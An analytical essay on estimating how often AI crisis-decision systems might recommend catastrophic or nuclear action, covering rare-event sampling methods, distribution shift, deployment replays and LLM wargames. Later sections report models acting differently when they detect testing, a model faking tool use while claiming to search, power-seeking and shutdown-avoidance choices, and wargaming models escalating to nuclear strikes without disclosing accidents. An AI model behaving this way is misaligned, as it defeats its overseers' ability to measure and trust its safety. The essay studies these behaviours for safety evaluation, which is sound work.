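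Kim and colleagues' search starts by drawing versions of a problem uniformly. The tester sees which ones fail, draws more versions with the same values as those failures, and repeats this several times. The final estimate weights each failure by its original frequency divided by its new one. This method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It could also distinguish between models that had all scored above 99.9%. On one problem, one model failed in 0.025% of versions and another in 0.061%, so the second was 2.4 times as likely to fail.

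The search needs a first failure to start from. If the opening rounds produce none, the tester has no reason to favor any value and keeps sampling uniformly. Kim and colleagues excluded the combinations of problem and model where failures were too rare to measure. A crisis system that has passed every test would be excluded too, unless the tester could start from milder errors.

The weights also depend on how often each condition occurs in real crises, which nobody knows. Suppose the hotline is silent in 1% of an operator's simulated crises, and the testers raise that to 50% because the system fails mostly when the hotline is silent. Each failure with a silent hotline then counts as one fiftieth of a failure. If hotlines actually go silent in 20% of real crises, the estimate will be about 20 times too low, and more runs won't correct it.

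### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, by passing through events of rising severity. If s is a severity score, L₁ to L₆ are rising thresholds and L₆ marks a catastrophic action, then

P(s ≥ L₆) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L₆, given s ≥ L₅)

If each of the six factors is 1 in 10, their product is 1 in a million. A hypothetical ladder for a crisis system might look like this.

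| Most severe action the system recommends | Chance, given that it reached the previous step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert level | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Move forces to the border | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Fire warning shots | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Strike one military target | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Strike command centres | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Use a nuclear weapon | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

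The tester runs 1,000 simulated crises, scores them and keeps the worst 100. The score of the mildest crisis among those 100 becomes the first threshold. The tester then makes small changes to the 100 crises, such as delaying a report or adding a missile track, and rejects any change that brings the score below the threshold. Once there are 1,000 crises again, the tester keeps the worst 100 and repeats the process. The rule for accepting changes also has to keep situations as common relative to one another as they are in the original input distribution. Otherwise, multiplying the fractions kept in each round would not estimate the probability of failure under that distribution.

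Six rounds take 5,500 runs, with 1,000 in the first round and 900 new ones in each of the others. With ordinary sampling, the tester would expect only one failure in a million runs. But the final estimate is the product of the rates measured in each round, so errors in those rates compound. If the tester measures 12% in every round when the true rate is 10%, the final estimate is three in a million instead of one in a million.

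Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried splitting on very small language models with one to four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token, and the severity score was the gap between that token's score and the highest score among the other tokens. They made small changes to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output, rather than to the text. The true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, came from Wu and Hilton, who had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

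The older methods were biased in opposite directions. Importance samplers that searched for inputs leading to the target token often found none for the rarest tokens and gave estimates of zero, which an operator could easily mistake for evidence of safety. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods divides each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines parts from different runs, so that 1,000 recordings yield a million combinations. It wrongly treats the parts as independent, and it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to another.

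The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. When they penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, the method that overestimated scored best. The operator of a nuclear warning system might well choose the same scoring. Parulekar and Liu don't present their own method as a way to certify that a model is safe, partly because the altered activations may not correspond to any text that could be fed to the model.

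Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on full-size models, including two commercial ones that they could reach only through the ordinary customer interface. They studied harmless but costly behaviour, such as answers that run on far too long. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. In the next round the threshold for the longest tenth was 1,719 tokens, and in the third it was 8,118. About a third of the answers in the fourth round reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

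0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

The whole procedure took 3,700 runs. The same number of ordinary runs would have contained about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate. Eshra and colleagues could compare splitting with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the averages agreed within the margin of error. The researchers make no claim about splitting's accuracy at much lower probabilities.

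They generated their prompts with a random procedure based on the vocabulary of a second language model. When they based the procedure on a different model, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They therefore describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. An operator could still use such a measure to compare two systems, or two versions of one system, on the same set of simulated crises. If the estimate were ten times higher for a new version, that would be a good reason to delay the update, even if neither estimate was close to the rate in a real war.

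### Extrapolating from the ten worst cases

Extreme-value extrapolation means fitting a curve to the worst cases observed and extending it to cases too rare to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict a model's behavior over tens of thousands of queries from a test with 100 to 1,000. They start with q(x), the probability that query x produces a harmful answer. Two queries may both have produced only safe answers so far even though one is a thousand times more likely to produce a harmful one, and the method uses this difference.

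They convert each q into a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme-value theory says that under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard curves. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel curve, for which the share of values below ψ is exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)), where μ sets the position of the curve and β its spread. The share above ψ is 1 minus this. For high scores, the term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is tiny, the share above ψ is approximately

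S(ψ) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The tester estimates a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries lies roughly where S is 1/n, which gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

In terms of probabilities, the line means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log qₙ by the same factor, which is less than 1 because a is negative. If qₙ is written as 1 in 10ᵏ, the same factor multiplies k.

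Suppose an operator tests 1,000 scenarios. The worst has an escalation probability of one in a million (10 to the power 6), and the tenth worst, which stands for the worst in 100, has one in 100 million (10 to the power 8). The power has fallen by a quarter, so it should fall by another quarter with each further step. (Jones and colleagues would fit all ten points, but two are enough to draw a line.)

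| Number of scenarios | Power of ten | Escalation probability in the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The last three rows are forecasts, and they are sensitive to the worst scenarios in the test. If the worst of the 1,000 scenarios had a probability of about one in three million instead of one in a million, the forecast for a million scenarios would be 1 in 3,100 instead of 1 in 340, a ninefold change from a threefold change in one measurement.

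Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They predicted the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time, because most of the scores come from ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

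The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, even though nearly three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. An operator who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

A second set of tests is closer to a crisis operator's concerns. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, and asked which would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions that increased its power or kept it from being switched off. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. When they forecast how common such prompts were, they were off by a factor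 of about 11 on average.

In these tests, however, the model chose between two written answers, which Jones and colleagues caution may not reflect how a model responds to open-ended prompts. A crisis system that picks the cautious answer from a list might still draft an aggressive plan when an officer asks for options, especially if the prompt doesn't include a cautious one.

Most crisis systems would need only modest extrapolation. A chatbot may answer billions of queries a day, but a warning system that makes 1,000 decisions per crisis would make only 10,000 in ten crises. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of that size. But they assumed that test queries and later queries came from the same distribution. The operator of a crisis system has much less reason to assume this than a chatbot developer, who can collect yesterday's queries.

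The methods can also be combined. Jones and colleagues often used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for q, because measuring q by repeated sampling took a lot of computation. Importance sampling reduces that computation. Angell and colleagues estimated q for part of their set of reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases in the rest. They split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both parts. A crisis operator could make the test harder by holding back whole types of crisis, such as all blockades, and checking whether their results can be predicted from the other types.

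### What the operator has to supply

All three methods give a probability relative to a stated input distribution. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates the difficulty this creates with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If nothing in the stated distribution indicates that year, a perfect estimator would correctly return zero. Hilton expects more from methods that examine a model's internals than from those that look only at its behaviour. The evidence so far is mixed, since importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's own experiments.

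The operator also needs a reliable judge of what counts as a failure. A judge that misses failures makes the estimate too low, but with importance sampling, a false alarm can distort the estimate more. In the earlier example, 400 of the 500 outputs from the altered version were harmless. The original system produces harmless outputs 99.99% of the time and the altered version 80% of the time, so each harmless output has a weight of 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of them as catastrophic, that error adds 1.25/500, or 0.25 percentage points, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate of 0.01%.

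500 outputs are few enough for a panel of officers to read. With splitting, the officers would have to score thousands of outputs for severity, which is harder than deciding yes or no.

### Does escalation rise smoothly or jump?

In the classic uses of these methods, severity is a number that rises in small steps, such as the length of a queue, which must reach 90 customers before it reaches 100. Yang and colleagues point out that many failures of AI agents have no such scale. An agent has either deleted important data or it hasn't, and a yes-or-no score doesn't show which of two harmless runs came closer to deleting it.

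In theory, the perfect score is the chance that the failure will eventually happen, given what the system has written so far. But before the system has written anything, that chance is the probability the tester wants to estimate. Calculating it directly would also mean summing over every possible continuation, and even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can produce about 10^47 different ten-token texts.

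Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by studying an outcome that can be measured on a scale. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. They cut a story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured harder text. They then corrected the results for that preference. Because every story has a readability score, the rule could favour text that was only slightly harder. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, and it produced none of them. They think small edits rarely lead to a text that produces the event when such texts are isolated from others.

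Escalation could be gradual or sudden. In a border war, a system might recommend a slightly larger strike after each enemy strike, so the crises in which it recommends hitting an airfield would be similar to those in which it recommends hitting a capital. But if bad data leads the system to conclude that missiles are in the air, it may go from recommending "keep watching" to "retaliate now" in one step.

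Splitting can miss a jump without any sign of it in the results. Suppose the ladder in the table is correct, and the system climbs it to a nuclear recommendation once in a million crises. Suppose it also misreads a test launch during an otherwise calm week once in 50,000 crises, and immediately recommends a nuclear strike. The true probability of a nuclear recommendation is then 21 in a million. The first 1,000 simulated crises have only a 2% chance of including such a misreading. If they don't include one, the tester keeps the 100 most heated crises and makes small changes to them, which will hardly ever produce a calm week with a test launch. The tester then reports one in a million, which is 21 times too low.

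Extrapolation requires q(x) to rise gradually from one scenario to the next, though it doesn't need degrees of catastrophe. If a system with no randomness passes all 1,000 test scenarios, q(x) is zero even in the ten worst cases, so there is no line to fit. Importance sampling can calculate its weights without a severity scale, but the altered version of the system has to fail in the same ways as the original. A version that is only more aggressive would recommend more strikes in heated crises but might not misread test launches any more often.

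The operator may be able to find a continuous score that underlies the system's recommendations. For example, a warning system might give a 2% chance that an attack is under way in one calm week and a 30% chance in another, but recommend "keep watching" both times. Parulekar and Liu's score similarly measures how close a token came to being chosen, even when the model chose a different one. A continuous score also avoids ties, which Eshra and colleagues warn can bias the result. If 400 of 1,000 crises end in the same recommendation to raise the alert level, the tester has no principled way to pick the worst 100.

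Such a scale needs testing too. The operator could use it to estimate the rate of unnecessary alerts, which might occur once in 1,000 crises, and compare the result with an estimate from ordinary sampling. If the two estimates disagree, the operator should not trust the scale for anything rarer. Agreement would show only that the scale works for alerts, because the system could still jump from an alert to a strike.

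## Does an estimate survive when the crisis differs from the tests?

Every estimate so far depends on how often each kind of situation appears in the tests, and a crisis changes those frequencies. Suppose an operator tests a decision system on many simulated situations, and 1 in 10,000 of them resembles a crisis. The system recommends a catastrophic action in half of the crisis-like situations and never in the others, so it fails in 1 of every 20,000 tests. In a real crisis, every situation is crisis-like, so the system fails half the time.

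The figure of 1 in 20,000 is correct for the tests, and more tests of the same kind would only make it more precise. The operator would learn more by sorting the results by type of situation. Among 20,000 tests, about two would resemble a crisis, and on average the system would fail in one of them. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but one failure in two should alarm the operator once those cases are separated from the rest.

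### How much worse can a crisis be?

Let T(x) be how often situation x occurs in the tests and C(x) how often it occurs in a crisis, with q(x) as before. If no situation is more than w times as common in the crisis as in the tests, then C(x) is at most w × T(x) for every x, and

crisis failure rate = sum of C(x) × q(x) ≤ w × sum of T(x) × q(x) = w × test failure rate

In the example, crisis-like situations are 10,000 times as common in the crisis as in the tests. Multiplying this by the failure rate in the tests, 1/20,000, gives a bound of one half. The system's failure rate in the crisis is also one half, so no tighter rule can hold in general.

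Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which amounts to setting w to 1. If w is higher, a clean test record is much weaker evidence of safety in a crisis. After 30,000 independent tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for the tests and w times that for the crisis.

| Largest increase in any situation's frequency (w) | Bound on the crisis failure rate after 30,000 clean tests |
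|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | none |

An operator can lower w by testing crisis-like situations more often, and doesn't need data from real crises to do so. A type of situation that makes up 1% of the tests can be at most 100 times as common in a crisis as in the tests, because it can't make up more than 100% of the crisis.

This works only if each type contains the same mix of cases in the tests as in a crisis. A tester may file two reports under "blockade, hotline silent" even though the system reacts to them very differently. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, rewording a request greatly changed a model's answers, but all the rewordings would have counted as one type of request.

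The bound also gives no protection against situations that never occur in the tests, because any multiple of zero is zero. If such situations make up a share u of the crisis, the most an operator can claim is

crisis failure rate ≤ w × test failure rate + u

If 2% of the decisions in a crisis arise in situations unlike anything in the tests (u = 2%), the system would make about 20 such decisions in a crisis with 1,000. Even 30 million clean tests can't bring the bound below 2%, because they don't cover those situations.

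Adding the whole of u is pessimistic because it assumes that the system fails on every new input. Learned systems often handle new inputs well, but a test score doesn't show which systems will.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. Training and test data rule out many bad systems but leave many systems that score about equally well and behave differently on new inputs.

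Suppose an engineer trains two copies of a warning system on the same simulated attacks, changing only the random seed, which sets their starting values and the order of the examples. In every simulated attack, the missile appears on both infrared and radar. One copy comes to rely mainly on infrared and the other on radar. Both score 99.9%, so the operator installs one without any reason to prefer it. If a war then begins and the enemy jams the radar, the two copies would give different answers about whether an attack is under way.

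Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its results by a statistically significant amount. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual calculation for claims that a new medical imaging model beats an old one, which raises the evidence needed for such claims. A ministry that compares two contractors' systems has the same problem, because part of the difference may come from the seed.

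*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how far ordinary test scores overstate the performance of malicious-prompt classifiers on new material. On held-out examples from the same datasets used in training, one classifier scored 0.997, meaning it ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. When the researchers held out a whole dataset for testing, the score averaged 0.912. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.3% to 8.8%, about 29-fold. Holding back all blockade scenarios is the same kind of test as holding out a whole dataset.

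D'Amour and colleagues also proposed stress tests, which *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) sorts into three kinds. Testers can test subgroups of the data separately, test on shifted data, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The last kind suits crisis systems because it needs no record of correct decisions. If swapping the order of two reports changes a recommendation from "wait" to "strike", the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing which recommendation was correct.

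An operator could also train several copies with different random seeds and compare their recommendations on unfamiliar crises. Where the copies disagree, the training data did not determine the behaviour. Agreement is less informative, because the copies all learned from the same simulated attacks and may share a mistake. A ministry that adapts a purchased model can usually repeat only its own part of the training, so it would see only part of the variation between copies.

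### Replaying old conversations

The most direct way to check a forecast is to write it down before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and lies about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release.

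The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

They compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. There were only 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Without that threshold, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

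Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremist content, which none of the models produced in response to these prompts. In actual use, the rate of such content rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies. Two systems that never fail a test look equally safe, even if one fails 18 times as often in use.

Williams and colleagues also compared predicted and actual rates across 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so the correlation could be this high even if forecasts were several times too high or too low. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

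A much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay what it was for the previous model, did about as well as the replays. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on the average score. They beat it for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates stayed about the same. An operator who wants warning of a change would still find the replays useful.

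The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

#### Where the error came from

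A replay can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use as well as on those from GPT-5.2's. The total error is then a product:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / rate on older conversations)

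The first factor compares conversations from the same period in different environments, while the second compares different conversations in the same environment. For the misbehaviours with the largest errors, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their replay software and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed that difference.

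A change of situations may still make an estimate much worse. Users ask a chatbot similar things from one season to the next, so w was probably small for most kinds of conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried a bigger shift, using public chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But even these chats were ordinary conversations between people and a chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

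#### What an operator could replay

A crisis operator lacks what this method mainly needs, which is recent traffic of the same kind. Replaying the millions of readings from the six quiet years in the earlier example would probably let the operator predict how often a new version would raise false alarms in a normal week. None of those readings come from a war between nuclear powers. Exercises supply some substitutes, but the people who design them decide what goes wrong and when.

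The operator can still use part of the method by replaying last month's sensor data through the test equipment and comparing the results with what the live system recommended. This would measure the environment factor in peacetime. If the results differ even on routine data, the operator has no good reason to trust the equipment's simulations of war.

In a replay, the new model also answers only one message, and the earlier replies come from the old model. This matters little for chat, since Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. It should matter more in a crisis, because a recommendation to disperse the bombers changes what the enemy does next.

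Like ordinary sampling, replays will usually miss very rare failures, and Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling as the remedy.

### When the system recognises a test

Tests can also differ from a crisis because the system may recognize them as tests. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the system behaves. A cue that appears in every test and in no real crisis makes every crisis situation new, so u in the bound above is 100% if the system reacts to the cue.

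Current models recognise ordinary tests easily. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests and 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much harder to recognise, and GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations.

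*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a more varied set of 746 records. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family. Small open models are worse at this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, and the best scored 0.71. When the researchers kept a prompt's format from revealing its purpose, the best score fell to 0.62, so much of the apparent awareness was a response to format.

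Evaluation awareness doesn't always show in a model's output, so Anthropic looks for it in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer.

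#### Does it change behaviour?

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when their input shows that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

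Researchers have also changed a model's awareness of being tested directly by altering its internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour also became more common without this awareness and less common with more of it.

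By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings and restrictions in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it either the right purpose of the test or a wrong one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

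In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed a model through part of its training. The share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, but its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the tests.

These findings are compatible if a model responds to what it infers the testers want, and sometimes infers wrongly. In a hazardous task in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, a model reasoned that the correct behaviour in a simulated test might be to refuse, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. For one model in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the runs with signs of test awareness were unsafe, against 39% of the others. Awareness may not have caused this difference, because it was not randomly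 assigned and the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be the ones where the danger is easiest to see. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes.

The wording of a test can also change how a model responds. Nayan and colleagues told models either that a harmful request was part of a real situation or that a grader would assess the reply. Both statements reduced compliance by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model. Crisis exercises are full of hypothetical language, so an operator should at least run the same scenarios without it.

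#### What this means for simulated crises

A decision system that recognises an exercise could therefore look more cautious or more aggressive than it would be in a real crisis. If it infers that the officers want to practise a war, it may recommend strikes that it would not recommend in a real one, and it may hold back if it infers that they are checking for restraint.

The size of the error depends on how often the system recognises tests and how strongly it reacts. Suppose it escalates in 1 of 1,000 crises it takes to be real, and a fifth as often in those it recognises as tests, which is about the drop peralice measured. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate will be about 3.6 times too low, and an operator can allow for that with a safety margin. But if it recognises 99.9% of the tests and never escalates in those, the measured rate will be 1,000 times too low.

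More realistic detail may not solve this. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models, finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario looks. Nuclear war is implausible however detailed the scenario. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios that gave the model an incentive to commit blackmail or murder. The company said it withheld the full results because the model so often recognised the test, and the company did not trust the results "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

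A system that has trained on thousands of simulated crises and no real one might mistake a real crisis for another simulation. Its behaviour in the tests would then carry over, and the tests would already have shown any recklessness that came from thinking nothing was at stake. The estimate is more likely to be wrong if the system can tell the difference, perhaps because the officers' messages are shorter and more frightened than in any exercise.

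An operator can measure some of this by running each scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, and by altering the system's internal activity if its parameters are available. The difference in escalation rates would show the direction and rough size of the effect. It would not show what the system does when it is convinced that the war is real, since the operator has no sure way to convince it.

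### Inputs chosen by a rival

So far, C(x) has been an unknown but fixed list of frequencies. In a real crisis, a rival chooses some of the inputs. If the rival controls a share a of them and knows which situation is most dangerous for the system, then

crisis failure rate = (1 − a) × average q + a × highest q the rival can bring about

Suppose the average chance of a catastrophic action is 1 in 100,000, which meant a risk of about 1% per crisis in the earlier example, but in one situation the chance is 1 in 2. If the rival can stage that situation just once, the risk rises to about 50%.

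A clean test record offers little protection against a rival who is looking for the system's weak points. A crisis that unfolds at random will usually miss the few fatal situations that the tests also missed, but a rival needs to find only one. If the system is built on a model that anyone can download, the rival can search that model with the same methods that testers use, and some of the weak points it finds may remain after the operator modifies the model. The operator's testers can also find and fix weak points, which leaves fewer for the rival, but they can't establish that none remain.

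Most rivals don't want to provoke a strike on themselves. They have more to gain from making a warning system miss an attack, though a third party might want the two sides to fight. Interfering with an adversary's AI could also cause unforeseen failures and accidental escalation, warns CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For example, a navy that jams radar and sends out decoys to hide its ships may produce a combination of readings that neither side has tested.

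CSET also describes how tampering with an AI system could lead to escalation even if the system makes no mistakes. A government that discovers the tampering may no longer know which of its forces it can rely on, and if war seems close, it may decide to escalate before it loses them. CSET recommends safeguards that detect tampering, which an operator can install on its own. It also recommends restraint in attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, but the operator depends on its rival for that.

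## What do simulated crises reveal about AI escalation?

In a wargame, as in a real crisis, each side reacts to what the other has just done, whereas a replayed conversation stops after one answer. Players choose actions for the states in a conflict, and a set of rules determines what happens next. If language models play every side, researchers can simulate a whole crisis without any officers and read the models' reasoning afterwards. Several of these games have ended in nuclear strikes. An operator needs to know how far such results apply to its own decision system in a real crisis.

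### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state has more nuclear weapons and the other has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

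In each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other side's next move, announce an action and then choose one. The choice doesn't have to match the announcement. They choose at the same time, from 30 options. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to where they were before the crisis. Eleven range from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the last ten range from a nuclear warning to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option has a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only the descriptions.

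The side that chooses the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nuclear options carry a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raises the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident learns that it was accidental.

None of the models ever chose a concession, though a losing model might fight less hard for a turn. The mildest action they took was returning to the pre-crisis positions, which they did in 45 decisions (about 7%). Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear warnings and strikes. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the game prompted them to consider doing so.

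The largest change in behaviour came with deadlines. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, a deadline fell between turns 12 and 20, and the side with less territory at that point would lose. GPT-5.2 took an action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike (a smaller weapon used on a military target) in one of its six appearances in the 40-turn games and in all eight in the deadline games. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, chance would produce a split this lopsided about three times in 1,000.

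GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, though accidents twice raised its lesser actions to that level. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive.

That briefing also makes it hard to attribute the escalation to the deadline alone, because it says that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another deadline scenario, a leader facing overthrow is told that "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios contain nothing comparable. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would do that.

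### What the 95% counts

Reports of the study apply its best-known figure, 95%, to different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in the headline, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applies it to the use of nuclear weapons. The paper gives 95% for both. In 95% of the games, both sides at least warned that they might use nuclear weapons, and in 95%, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, also describes nuclear use as near-universal.

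The paper gives only percentages, but both are consistent with 20 of 21 games. In the game without a strike, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning.

Even the second count, of 20 games, may include some without a nuclear explosion. It includes every action with a score of 450 or more, and two of the options in that range are threats of a strategic strike on targets such as major cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat without getting the full territorial benefit, which the rules withhold until someone has used a nuclear weapon. Accidents may also have raised the scores of some milder actions to 450 or more. The models may therefore have deliberately used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games.

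A result of 20 out of 21 games gives an exact 95% interval of about 76% to 99.9% for the underlying rate. If the true rate were 76%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 20 or more, and if it were 99.9%, there would be the same chance of seeing 20 or fewer. This calculation treats the games as independent, but three models played seven scenarios, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Even a perfect interval would describe only how often these three models reach the nuclear level against each other, in these seven scenarios and under these rules. It would not account for how the operator's own system, enemy and crisis differ from those simulated.

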